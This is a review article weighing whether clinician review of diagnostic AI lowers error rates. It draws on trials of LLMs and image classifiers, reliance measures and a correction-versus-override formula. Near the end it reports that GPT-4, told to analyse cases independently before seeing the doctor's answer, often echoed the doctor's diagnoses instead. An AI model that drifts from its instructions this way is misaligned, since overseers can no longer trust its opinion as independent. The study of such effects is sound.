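# Clinician oversight of AI-assisted diagnosis: does it reduce errors or only add time and cost?

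## What clinician oversight means and why it is required

Clinician oversight means that a doctor or other clinician reviews an AI system's diagnostic output and has the power to change or reject it. The two main kinds of system are image classifiers and large language models (LLMs). Image classifiers mark signs of disease on X-rays, scans and photographs. LLMs, which are trained on text and answer questions in ordinary language, take in a patient's history and test results and return a list of possible diagnoses. About three-quarters of the 1,400 AI-enabled devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared by early 2026 were for radiology, the reading of medical images, according to Knowable Magazine.

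Professional bodies mostly treat a human check as the default. The chief executive of the American Medical Association (AMA) told Axios in August 2026 that "physicians have to be in the loop" (Owens, 2026, *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*). The American College of Physicians holds that AI should support doctors' decisions, not replace them. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues, 2026) cites this position to argue against it. While the software was plainly worse than the doctor, few people had reason to ask whether the check improved the result, but now there is reason to ask.

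### How an AI result reaches a patient

For example, a lifelong smoker might see a general practitioner (GP) about a cough and weight loss, and the GP requests a chest X-ray. The hospital's system sends the image to the software, which scores how likely it is to show something abnormal. The software labels the X-ray "abnormal" if the score is above a threshold that someone has set in advance, and "normal" if it is below. A radiologist then opens the X-ray with the label beside it and writes the report that goes back to the GP.

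The radiologist's role is also a legal duty in the UK, where the rules on medical radiation require a human to sign the report. In *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) use the example of a smoker with symptoms to explain why a report must do more than label the X-ray. Even if the software correctly calls the X-ray normal, the patient may still need a CT scan because of their symptoms, which an AI-generated report may not take into account.

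Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a hospital patient with a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that has travelled to the lungs, who improved at first and then got worse. The medical team suspected that the medication was not working. An LLM made by OpenAI, working from the medical records, correctly pointed instead to the patient's history of lupus, an autoimmune disease that can inflame the heart.

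That case comes from *Superhuman performance of a large language model* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), which *Science* published in April 2026. The researchers took 79 cases from a Boston emergency department and gave the model each patient's record as it stood at arrival, at the first examination by a doctor, and at admission. Each time, the model returned a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain the symptoms. Two physicians graded the lists without knowing whether a person or a machine had produced them. The lists did not affect anyone's treatment. In ordinary use, a doctor would see the list on a screen and have to decide whether to order a test, go back to the bedside or ignore it. The model also worked only from text, whereas a doctor can see and hear the patient.

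### Forms of oversight

A hospital can put the clinician at several points along these routes. In order of decreasing human involvement, the arrangements are:

- AI as optional adviser. The clinician makes the diagnosis and consults the software only if they want to, much as they might ask a colleague.
- AI as second reader. The clinician and the software both read the case, and a disagreement prompts another look. A German breast-screening study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, included a "safety net" of this kind for suspicious scans that a radiologist had passed as normal.
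- Case-by-case review, often called "human in the loop". The software answers first, and a clinician approves, edits or rejects every answer before anyone uses it.
- Review of flagged cases only. The software releases some results itself and passes the rest to a clinician. Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?* describes the company's ChestLink product in these terms: it reports the films that it classes as normal with high confidence, and a radiologist reads any film with the slightest suspicion of an abnormality.
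- Supervision of the system, often called "human on the loop". The software acts first. Clinicians audit its work afterwards and step in on some cases. Nash and colleagues suggest, for instance, that radiologists report a random selection of the films that the AI has called normal.
- No clinician. The result goes straight to the patient or triggers the next step of care. IDx-DR, a system for diagnosing diabetic eye disease, comes near this. Price (2024), in *Comment on Chapters 1 and 4*, gives it as an example of a tool that offers widely what once needed an ophthalmologist.

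Writers define the types of oversight differently. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, use "human on the loop" for any system that acts before a person has looked, whether staff later see flagged cases or a sample. They reserve "automated" for systems with established rules for passing cases to staff, so even these systems require some human work. They also describe silent deployment, in which the software runs on real patients and logs its output without showing it to anyone who makes decisions. Silent deployment is a test, not a form of oversight, and lets a hospital measure the accuracy of AI alone, meaning its output without any human changes.

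Software described as "autonomous" may still need a physician's approval. The May 2026 revision of the AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, a guide to the codes that American doctors use for billing, recognises three levels of autonomous software. Level I software recommends a diagnosis or treatment that a physician must accept or reject, so a physician still reviews each case. Level II software goes ahead unless a physician stops it first, and Level III software starts treatment and continues until a physician intervenes. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, draw their main boundary between software that prepares an order for a clinician to release and software that carries out the order without approval for that particular patient. They classify each task separately, so a single product can fall on both sides.

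### Sensitivity, specificity and the two kinds of error

A diagnostic test can be wrong in two ways. A false negative misses a disease that is present, and a false positive reports one that is absent. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test detects. Specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, ran an AI tool on the chest X-rays of 1,529 Danish patients, with these results:

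| | AI label: abnormal | AI label: normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film really abnormal | 1,090 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives) | 1,100 |
| Film really normal | 309 (false positives) | 120 (true negatives) | 429 |

The software had a sensitivity of 99.1% (1,090 of 1,100) and a specificity of 28.0% (120 of 429). The hospitals' own radiology reports had a sensitivity of 72.3%. Comparing sensitivity alone overstates the software's advantage, because it labelled 1,399 of the 1,529 films abnormal and would miss few abnormal films at that rate.

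Lowering the threshold for flagging disease catches more cases but raises more false alarms. Nash and colleagues want sensitivity prioritized wherever software reports films without a radiologist. They note that studies that set the threshold for sensitivity above 99% had specificities between 28% and 67%.

How common the disease is matters as much as the threshold. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies, the largest of which covered 1,309,443 films from visa-screening centres in the United Arab Emirates. The software had a sensitivity of 96.2% and a specificity of 72.5%. Because only about 1.5% of the films were abnormal, it produced 354,308 false alarms and 18,883 true detections, a ratio of nearly nineteen to one. It also missed 749 abnormal films. To find those, a reviewer would have had to search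 the 936,252 films classified as normal, of which one in every 1,250 was abnormal.

To measure how often the AI or its reviewer is wrong, researchers compare their diagnoses with a reference standard, which is the best available version of the right answer. It is often the judgment of a panel of experts or the result of a later, more certain test. Without a good reference standard, researchers can't determine these error rates.

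### Diagnostic error without AI

Doctors working without AI make many diagnostic mistakes. In *The economics of diagnostic safety*, an OECD working paper, Slawomirski, Kelly and colleagues (2025) estimate that up to 15% of diagnoses are inaccurate, delayed or wrong. They put the direct cost at 17.5% of health spending, counting diseases that doctors miss, mistake for something else or diagnose needlessly. This is about 1.8% of GDP in a country that spends a tenth of its GDP on health. Halving the error rate could save 8% of health spending. According to an OECD policy brief from the same project, most people will experience at least one diagnostic error in their lives.

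Direct counts of diagnostic errors are rarer than estimates. One hospital study, *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* (2026), found errors in 52 of 347 patients (15%). Of those 52 patients, 43 were harmed, five of them seriously. Knowable Magazine puts the average human error rate in reading medical images at 3 to 5%, or about 40 million errors a year worldwide.

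*Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home* (2025) cites an estimate of 12 million diagnostic errors a year in US outpatient care. It also cites a government estimate of more than 7.4 million possible misdiagnoses in US emergency departments, but notes that this figure was extrapolated from four small studies, all from outside the United States.

Both sides of the oversight debate cite these numbers. If diagnosis goes wrong this often, a second opinion from a machine could do a lot of good. But the clinician checking the machine comes from the profession that made the errors.

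### The argument for oversight

The case for requiring a clinician's check depends on five premises.

The first premise is that the AI makes mistakes. In the Boston emergency cases, the model named the right diagnosis, or one very close to it, in 65.8% of cases on arrival and 79.7% on admission. It therefore failed in about a third of cases on arrival and a fifth on admission. The two physicians in the comparison failed more often at every stage. The model dates from December 2024 and newer ones are stronger, but the premise holds if they make any errors at all. AI drafts of imaging reports also contain errors. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* (2026) summarises a large study of chest X-ray reports. Readers marked missed findings in 18.5% of their ratings of AI drafts and 17.8% of their ratings of radiologists' reports, and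 false findings in 11.3% and 9.7% respectively.

Second, clinicians can recognise the AI's errors. The radiologist Curtis Langlotz gave Knowable Magazine a hypothetical case in which an AI detects 95% of the nodules on lung scans and radiologists detect 90%. He argues that the radiologists will still find some of the 5% that the AI missed, because people and software fail on different cases. If he is right, a reviewer can be less accurate than the AI and still be useful. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on health care quality, calls the clinician the "final filter" for AI output. It adds that this depends on reviewers being effective and consistent, which they are not always, partly because of automation bias, the acceptance of a suggestion without proper scrutiny. Price notes that designers and regulators tend to picture a well-trained doctor with enough time, but the person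 who actually does the checking may have neither the training nor the time.

The third premise is that clinicians correct the AI's errors without changing its correct answers to wrong ones. The correction rate is the share of wrong AI answers that the reviewer corrects, and the wrongful override rate is the share of correct AI answers that the reviewer makes wrong. A hospital cannot calculate either rate if it counts only how often its doctors overrule the software. Poursoltan and colleagues cite a study in which AI and human staff extracted quality measures from hospital records. The AI was correct in nearly half of the cases where they disagreed.

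Fourth, the gain has to be worth the time and money. A radiologist who spends time checking one X-ray has less time for others. Nash and colleagues report that the UK has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs and that an estimated 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report. A check that catches one dangerous error in a hundred cases may be worthwhile in one clinic but not in another, depending on what the error would have led to and which patients are waiting.

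The last premise is that a clinician gives the patient something besides accuracy. *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (UVA Research News, 2026) summarises an article by the physicians Parsons and Rodman, who accept that AI increasingly matches or surpasses doctors at diagnosis. They argue that doctors are still needed because no AI, however accurate, can weigh a patient's circumstances, accept risk and take responsibility for the outcome. Price adds dignity as a reason, since some patients may object to a machine making decisions about them at all. Price also notes that doctors have a self-interested motive, because control over the decision protects their jobs and standing.

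Review reduces error only if all of the first four premises hold. A clinician who cannot spot the software's mistakes, or who introduces as many errors as they correct, does not make the diagnosis more accurate. The point about care and responsibility could still hold in that case, but it only supports having a clinician with the patient. A clinician can explain a diagnosis and answer for the treatment without having checked every output of the software.

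### The opposing claim

Critics of mandatory review say that it adds delay and cost and may make diagnosis worse. Emanuel and colleagues make this case in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. They say that generative AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at drawing out relevant information, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment in line with guidelines and managing chronic disease. They expect the gap to widen as models improve and as doctors who rely on AI get out of practice. They argue that when AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than the two together, so a human who corrects the AI will on balance do harm.

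*Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), in *BMJ Digital Health & AI*, also reports that AI systems can outperform people who have access to the same systems on complex medical reasoning, but cautions that tests of this reasoning do not reflect the breadth or depth of clinical practice. Emanuel and colleagues expect AI to be ready to work without a doctor on some tasks by 2030. In its summary of their article, epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, points out that payment, regulation and liability are still built around a supervising human.

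The physician Robert Wachter had criticised the article, and *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026) includes a reply from Emanuel and Baker-Butler, who co-wrote it. They compare keeping the doctor in the loop to letting people drive cars with automatic safety features when self-driving cars would kill fewer people. Wachter concedes much of their argument, including that doctors "may sometimes get in the way" when the AI has a well-prepared set of facts, but they disagree about what else doctors do. Wachter compares doctors to a hotel doorman, whose job looks like opening a door until the hotel installs an automatic one and discovers what else he did. Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that a doorman's mistakes do not kill anyone, and that whatever else doctors contribute has to outweigh the accuracy patients lose by keeping them involved.

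## When a reviewer lowers the error rate and when a reviewer raises it

Emanuel and colleagues argue that once AI alone is better than people alone, it is also better than the two together. Defenders of oversight point to studies in which doctors diagnose better with AI than without it. Both sides can be right about the same study, because doctors using AI can do better than doctors alone and still do worse than AI alone.

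### Three comparisons

Researchers can compare a clinician who uses AI with a clinician working alone, with the AI working alone, or with whichever of those two does better. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, call an improvement over the human alone "augmentation" and an improvement over both "synergy". They describe an experiment in which people did several tasks with advice from software that was right 73% of the time. On two of the tasks the accuracy was:

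| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The advice helped people on both tasks. People with AI did better than either alone on the bird task, but worse than the AI alone on the hotel reviews.

The right comparison depends on the decision. A hospital considering software for its radiologists needs to know whether they read films better with it than without it. A regulator deciding whether to require a radiologist's check needs to know how accurate the AI is alone, because that is what patients would get if nobody checked. For someone free to choose any arrangement, the right benchmark is whichever is more accurate alone, the clinician or the AI.

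Many studies don't report how the AI performs alone, which the regulator needs to know. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, found 67 diagnostic studies that compared clinicians with and without AI, and only 36 of them also reported the AI's performance alone. Without that figure, collaboration can look like a success even when the AI does better alone. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (2026), accuracy was 37.2% for unaided clinicians, 57.5% for clinicians with an LLM's suggestions, and 77.1% for the LLM alone.

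### The error rate after review

Suppose that a clinician reviews every answer an AI gives. The AI gets a share *e* of cases wrong. The reviewer corrects a share *c* of those errors (the correction rate), so *e*(1 − *c*) of all cases stay wrong. The AI gets the remaining 1 − *e* of cases right, and the reviewer changes a share *f* of those to wrong answers (the wrongful override rate), which adds (1 − *e*)*f*. The error rate after review is therefore:

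*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Review lowers the error rate only if the errors it removes, *ec*, outnumber the errors it adds, (1 − *e*)*f*. Solving for *e* gives the condition:

*e* > *f* / (*c* + *f*)

Take an invented reviewer who corrects half of the AI's errors and spoils 3% of its correct answers. The break-even point is 0.03 / 0.53, or about 5.7%. Over 1,000 cases, the results at different AI error rates are:

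| AI error rate | Errors before review | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 100 | 24 | 124 |
| 10% | 100 | 50 | 27 | 77 |
| 5.7% | 57 | 28 | 28 | 57 |
| 2% | 20 | 10 | 29 | 39 |
| 1% | 10 | 5 | 30 | 35 |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row, but removes nearly a quarter of the errors when the AI errs in 10% of cases and almost doubles them when it errs in 2%. A more accurate AI leaves the reviewer fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to change wrongly. When the AI errs in 2% of cases, a reviewer who corrects half the errors still raises the overall error rate if they wrongly change more than about one in 98 correct answers. At 1%, the limit is about one in 198.

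The break-even point depends on the ratio of *f* to *c*, so a more cautious reviewer who corrects 25% of errors and spoils 1.5% of correct answers would have the same break-even point of 5.7%. A reviewer who approves everything has a *c* and an *f* of zero, so the hospital pays for the reviewer's time and the error rate doesn't change.

A doctor at the other extreme disregards the AI and diagnoses every patient from scratch. The error rate after review is then the doctor's own, which is lower than the AI's only if the doctor is more accurate. A less accurate doctor can still improve on the AI by accepting most of its answers and overriding it only where it is more likely to be wrong than the doctor is. Langlotz's hypothetical radiologist is useful if he adds nodules that the AI missed without dismissing the ones it found.

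In practice *c* and *f* tend to move together, since a reviewer who is readier to overrule the AI will do so more often both when it is wrong and when it is right. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) illustrates this trade-off by comparing two arrangements. In one, people saw the AI's advice before settling on an answer. In the other, a person and the AI answered separately, and a second person settled any disagreement. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice rejected it in 80% of disagreements, while the tiebreakers did so in 47%. The tiebreak arrangement was still more accurate overall, because the AI was right in 77% of cases and the tiebreakers were much better at confirming its correct answers than the advised people were at giving up their own wrong ones.

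### Errors that clinicians and AI share

A reviewer can't correct an error that they would also make, and a case with misleading symptoms or a poor image is hard for both doctors and AI. A doctor who is right on 80% of all cases will therefore probably be right on fewer than 80% of the cases that the AI gets wrong.

Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, measured this overlap on 2,133 written patient cases, using five LLMs from 2023 and 2024 and more than 40,000 answers from physicians. Each LLM listed five possible diagnoses, and the right one was missing in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. Individual physicians named the right diagnosis in about half of all cases, and in 30% to 38% of the cases that a model had missed. They were less reliable where the LLM needed correcting, but still knew the answer about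 a third of the time.

These physicians never saw the LLMs' answers, so the figures measure how much knowledge a reviewer could bring, but not how much of it a reviewer would use. Zöller and colleagues then merged the lists with a formula that gave more weight to higher-ranked diagnoses and to more accurate sources. Adding one physician's list improved the results of every LLM, even though four of the five LLMs were more accurate than the average physician. This is good evidence for Langlotz's view that a less accurate human can add something. It is weaker evidence that review reduces errors, because a formula combined the two opinions and no doctor could reject the LLM's answer. Newer models also make fewer errors, and the remaining errors may be harder for a doctor to spot.

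When a doctor and an AI make the same wrong diagnosis, it is hard to tell whether the AI misled the doctor. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), doctors saw a wrong AI suggestion in 51 consultations and gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of them (57%). In another group, the AI ran in the background and the doctors could not see its suggestions. It was wrong in 47 of those consultations, and the doctors made the same mistake in 19 (40%). Many of the 29 errors would probably have happened even if the doctors had not seen the AI's suggestion, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

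Sometimes the AI causes reviewers to make the same errors it does. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (2025), eight pathologists used an AI model to review tissue slides and missed 35 diagnoses, 19 of them on slides the model had also got wrong. These shared errors came from only six cases, with features such as artefacts or awkwardly cut tissue. In four of the six, pathologists had found the cancer when they reviewed the slide without AI.

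*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which the benefit of AI advice is the value of the information it adds to what the doctor already knows, minus a penalty for using the advice badly. The paper focuses on one mistake, "correlation neglect", which means treating the AI's opinion as independent of the doctor's own when both rest on the same evidence. Suppose a doctor suspects a disease because of an abnormal blood test, and an AI that has read the same test suggests the same disease. The doctor may become much more confident, in effect counting the test twice.

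The consequences depend on how much of the AI's information the doctor already has. If there is little overlap, the doctor and AI together do best at first, but AI alone overtakes them as it improves. If the overlap is moderate, a weak AI makes the doctor worse, a stronger one makes the pair better than either alone, and an even stronger one does best without the doctor. If the overlap is high, the pair never does best. In all three cases, AI alone eventually does best, provided that the AI keeps improving and doctors do not get better at using it. The table above shows the same result, with *c* and *f* fixed while *e* falls. This result comes from a model, though, and training or a better arrangement of the work could change how doctors use the advice.

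### Errors that do more harm than others

The formula counts every error equally, but a missed cancer is usually worse than an unnecessary scan. To allow for this, let *s* be the average harm from the errors the reviewer corrects and *t* the average harm from the errors the reviewer adds. Review then reduces total harm when *ecs* is greater than (1 − *e*)*ft*.

In the invented example with an AI error rate of 2%, the reviewer corrects 10 errors and adds about 29. Review would still do more good than harm if the average corrected error were at least three times as harmful as the average added one. That could easily be true of a radiologist who catches tumours the AI missed but also orders some needless follow-up scans. If the radiologist instead tends to dismiss real tumours that the AI has marked, weighting the errors by harm strengthens the case against review.

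Some wrong diagnoses of the same case can also be more dangerous than others. In the pathology study, a head and neck specialist accepted the AI's label of "high-grade dysplasia", an advanced precancerous change, for a tissue sample that contained invasive cancer. This mistake was less dangerous than calling the sample low-grade or missing the lesion.

Many errors in diagnosis make no difference to treatment. *Artificial intelligence for pediatric fracture detection* (2026) studied children's X-rays in an emergency department where staff revised some diagnoses the next day. Only nine of the revisions (17.3%) led to a relevant change in treatment. A hospital that counted every revision as a prevented harm would overestimate the value of its checks several times over.

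### Measuring reliance on AI

Researchers need to separate two failures to find out whether people use AI advice well. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Someone who relies on AI appropriately can tell which advice is correct and follows only that advice.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, developed a pair of measures for experiments in which people answer a question, see the AI's answer and then decide whether to change their own:

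- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switches to the AI's answer, out of those where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the person keeps their own answer, out of those where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong.

An ideal user would score 100% on both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Someone who always defers to the AI scores 100% on the first and zero on the second, and someone who always ignores it scores the reverse.

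### The CORA study

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used these measures to study 46 physicians working in dermatology. They built CORA, a system that searches clinical guidelines and a textbook for relevant passages. An LLM answers from those passages, and CORA shows the passages beside the answer as citations.

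Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. On each question, they first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer, rated whether each cited passage supported it, and kept or changed their own answer. Nobody told them whether CORA was right.

The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 answers they had first got wrong and changed 23 from right to wrong. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved and one got worse.

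The physicians switched to CORA's answer in 110 of the 171 cases (64.3%) where they were wrong and it was right, and kept their own answer in 31 of the 48 cases (64.6%) where they were right and it was wrong. Chanda and colleagues point out that the second percentage would have been close to zero if the physicians had simply deferred to CORA. The physicians could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but they still gave up about a third of their correct answers when CORA gave a different one.

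The citations had a large influence on when they gave way:

| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to CORA's answer when it was right and they were wrong | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Kept their own answer when they were right and CORA was wrong | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians resisted a wrong answer 92% of the time when they saw no support for it, but only 34.8% of the time when a citation seemed to support it. A cited passage can seem to support a wrong answer if it discusses the right disease or drug but lacks the evidence needed to settle the question.

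The physicians had good reason to pay attention to the citations. On questions where most of the physicians rating them thought at least one citation supported CORA, its answer was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% on the others. Paying attention to citations helped the physicians correct their own mistakes, but it also put them at risk of accepting a wrong answer from CORA that looked well supported.

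The estimate of resistance is based on only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random. The questions with misleading passages may also have been harder to answer. No group reconsidered its answers without CORA, so part of the improvement may have come from taking a second look.

### Why the CORA figures are not correction and override rates

The study's percentages shouldn't be put into the formula for review, because the formula starts with the AI's answer and describes what a reviewer does to it, whereas the physicians in the CORA study started with their own answer and decided whether to give it up. The 110 corrected answers were the physicians' errors, not CORA's. Relative AI reliance covers cases where the AI was right, so it can't be the correction rate *c*, which covers cases where the AI was wrong. Relative self-reliance is not *c* either, because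 it leaves out the 44 cases in which the physician and the AI were both wrong at first. The physicians corrected none of these.

The study's counts imply that CORA alone was right in 644 of the same 736 decisions (87.5%). Physicians who had its help did much better than they had without it, but they were right in only 608 (82.6%).

CORA was wrong on 92 questions, and the physician's final answer was right on 31 (34%) of them. On the 644 questions that CORA got right, the physician's final answer was wrong on 67 (10%), mostly because the physician had kept a wrong first answer. A reviewer with a *c* of 34% and an *f* of 10% would lower the error rate only if the AI was wrong in more than about 24% of cases, but CORA was wrong in only 12.5%.

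Even these results do not measure case-by-case review, in which the clinician usually sees the AI's answer before making a diagnosis. A doctor who has not committed to a diagnosis has none to defend, and so might override fewer of the AI's correct answers but also accept more of its wrong ones.

*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), a study of ear images, reported a similar pattern of changed answers. In 1,300 assessments, clinicians corrected 384 of their own errors after seeing the AI's output and changed 46 correct diagnoses to incorrect ones. In 33 of those 46, the AI had agreed with the clinician's correct first answer, so bad advice does not explain most of them.

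Reviewers who overrule an accurate system on a hunch will mostly be wrong. The clinicians initially disagreed with the AI in 499 assessments. They were right in 95.9% of the 395 cases where they then accepted its recommendation, but in only 31.7% of the 104 where they rejected it. Professors of otology, the study of the ear, rejected the AI's recommendation more often than trainees did, but even they were right in only 11 of their 26 rejections.

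### Pooled analyses of people working with AI

Researchers have combined the results of many such experiments, often using Hedges' *g* to put different kinds of score on one scale. Hedges' *g* is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual results. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 is a medium one.

Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were more accurate than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate (*g* = −0.54).

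Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust advice about it. This would explain the experiment with birds and hotel reviews, where the same design produced a gain on one task and a loss on the other. It also means that early studies of medical AI, in which the doctor was often more accurate than the AI, are a poor guide to how review affects errors when the AI is more accurate.

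Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, which includes LLMs. They used AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers, and the October 2026 version covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). Only 171 of the results could also be compared with AI alone, and on those the combination did worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The loss shrank to −0.20 when the most unusual experiments were excluded. Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, but the experiments differed in too many other ways to show that this was the cause.

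Both analyses include students and paid online workers as well as doctors, and some of the tasks are non-medical. The clinical evidence is similar but more limited. Fitton (2025), in *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, quotes findings by Peng Liu and three colleagues from 52 clinical studies. AI improved clinicians' performance, but clinicians using AI rarely did better than both clinicians alone and AI alone. Junior clinicians gained more than senior ones. Clinicians also gained more when they saw the case and the AI's output at the same time than when they judged the case first, as the physicians in the CORA study did.

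Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found only ten eligible studies of clinicians working with LLMs up to June 2025, and could combine only two to estimate diagnostic accuracy. Clinicians with an LLM were an estimated 1.59 times as likely to be right as clinicians alone, but the confidence interval, 0.08 to 32.74, is too wide to rule out either a large benefit or a large harm. In the studies that also tested the LLM alone, adding a clinician did not always improve on the LLM's performance.

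The most favourable figure comes from Strong and colleagues, who reviewed 140 studies of clinicians working with AI and classed 121 (86%) as positive. They warn against reading this as an estimate of how well collaboration works. A study could count as positive because the work went faster or staff liked the system, and results were compared with human practice without AI. A hospital could therefore have positive results on all these measures and still make more diagnostic errors than if it had left the AI's answers unchanged.

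## Trials of doctors using language models

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial, run in late 2023, of whether access to OpenAI's GPT-4 helped doctors to diagnose. The participants were 50 US physicians in general specialties, about half of them still in training. Half of the physicians could use GPT-4 alongside their usual sources, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate, and the other half had only the usual sources. Each doctor had an hour to work through up to six written patient cases. The cases were unpublished, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers in training.

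For each vignette, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, the most likely diagnosis and up to three next steps. Physicians who did not know which doctors had used GPT-4 graded the answers on a 19-point scale. The final diagnosis earns only two points and the next steps another two, so the scores mostly measure how well a doctor set out the reasoning. A score of 76% does not mean the doctor diagnosed 76% of the patients correctly.

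Doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was two percentage points, with a confidence interval from −4 to 8. GPT-4 alone, given a prompt the researchers had refined, had a median score of 92%. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, notes that the interval rules out a large benefit but not a modest one, so the trial did not show that GPT-4 makes no difference.

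All 22 doctors whose chat records survived had used GPT-4, so refusal to use it does not explain the result. They had no training in how to question it. They may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions, but the trial tested none of these explanations.

The same group's next trial had a better result. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 92 physicians worked through five cases about how to manage a patient. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points (confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2) and added about two minutes per case, according to the review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*. The review cautions that the two trials differed in the task, the information available and the scoring, any of which might explain their different results.

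GPT-4's own performance also differed between the trials. On the management cases, Brodeur and colleagues report median scores of 34% for doctors without GPT-4, 41% for doctors with it and 42% for GPT-4 alone. The doctors who used it scored almost as high as the model, but the gap between unaided doctors and the model was much smaller than in the diagnostic trial.

### Combining the doctor's opinion with the AI's

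Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tried to close the gap by changing how doctors and the AI worked together. They gave GPT-4 a long set of standing instructions, without retraining it, and tested it with 70 physicians on the same six vignettes and the same scale. After the doctor and the AI had each analysed a case, the AI wrote a synthesis showing which of them had proposed each diagnosis, where they disagreed, and the evidence for and against each one.

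The researchers compared using the AI before and after answering a case. In the "first opinion" group, 27 clinicians read the AI's analysis before writing their own. In the "second opinion" group, 43 clinicians answered alone, pasted the case and their answers into the system, and then kept or revised those answers.

Clinicians scored 85% when they used the AI as a first opinion, 82% when they used it as a second opinion, and 75% with conventional resources. No separate group worked without AI throughout, so the 75% comes from the second-opinion group's first answers. That group's gain of about seven points may include some benefit from looking at the case again. A second look cannot explain the first-opinion group's advantage of about ten points, because that comparison is between different doctors who had each answered once.

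For AI alone, the paper gives 90% in the abstract and 87% in the results. The first may be the rounded median, which the discussion gives as 89.5%, and the second the mean. Neither group of clinicians differed significantly from AI alone, but the AI figure rests on only 30 answers, too few to show that the clinicians and the AI performed equally well. The scoring may also have understated the AI's ability, because the AI was told to suggest seven next steps without ranking them and the graders counted only the first three.

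Everett and colleagues also separately analyzed the four points for the final diagnosis and next steps, the part of the answer that would most directly affect a patient. In the second-opinion group, this score rose in 52 of 146 cases (36%) and fell in 12 (8%). Eleven of the 12 lost one point and the other lost two. More than four cases improved for each one that got worse, which is a net benefit if the errors corrected and introduced are equally serious. The trial did not measure how much harm the worse decisions would have done, which Everett and colleagues say a safety assessment would need to measure.

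On the same four points, the first-opinion group did 8.9 percentage points better than the second-opinion group, possibly because the AI's opinion was less independent when it came second. GPT-4 had instructions to analyse the case before considering the doctor's answer, but it did not always do so. In 48% of a sample of second-opinion cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses. When the AI had not seen a doctor's answer, its list matched a doctor's three diagnoses for the same vignette only 3% of the time. The AI's agreement with a doctor may therefore partly reflect the doctor's own answer.

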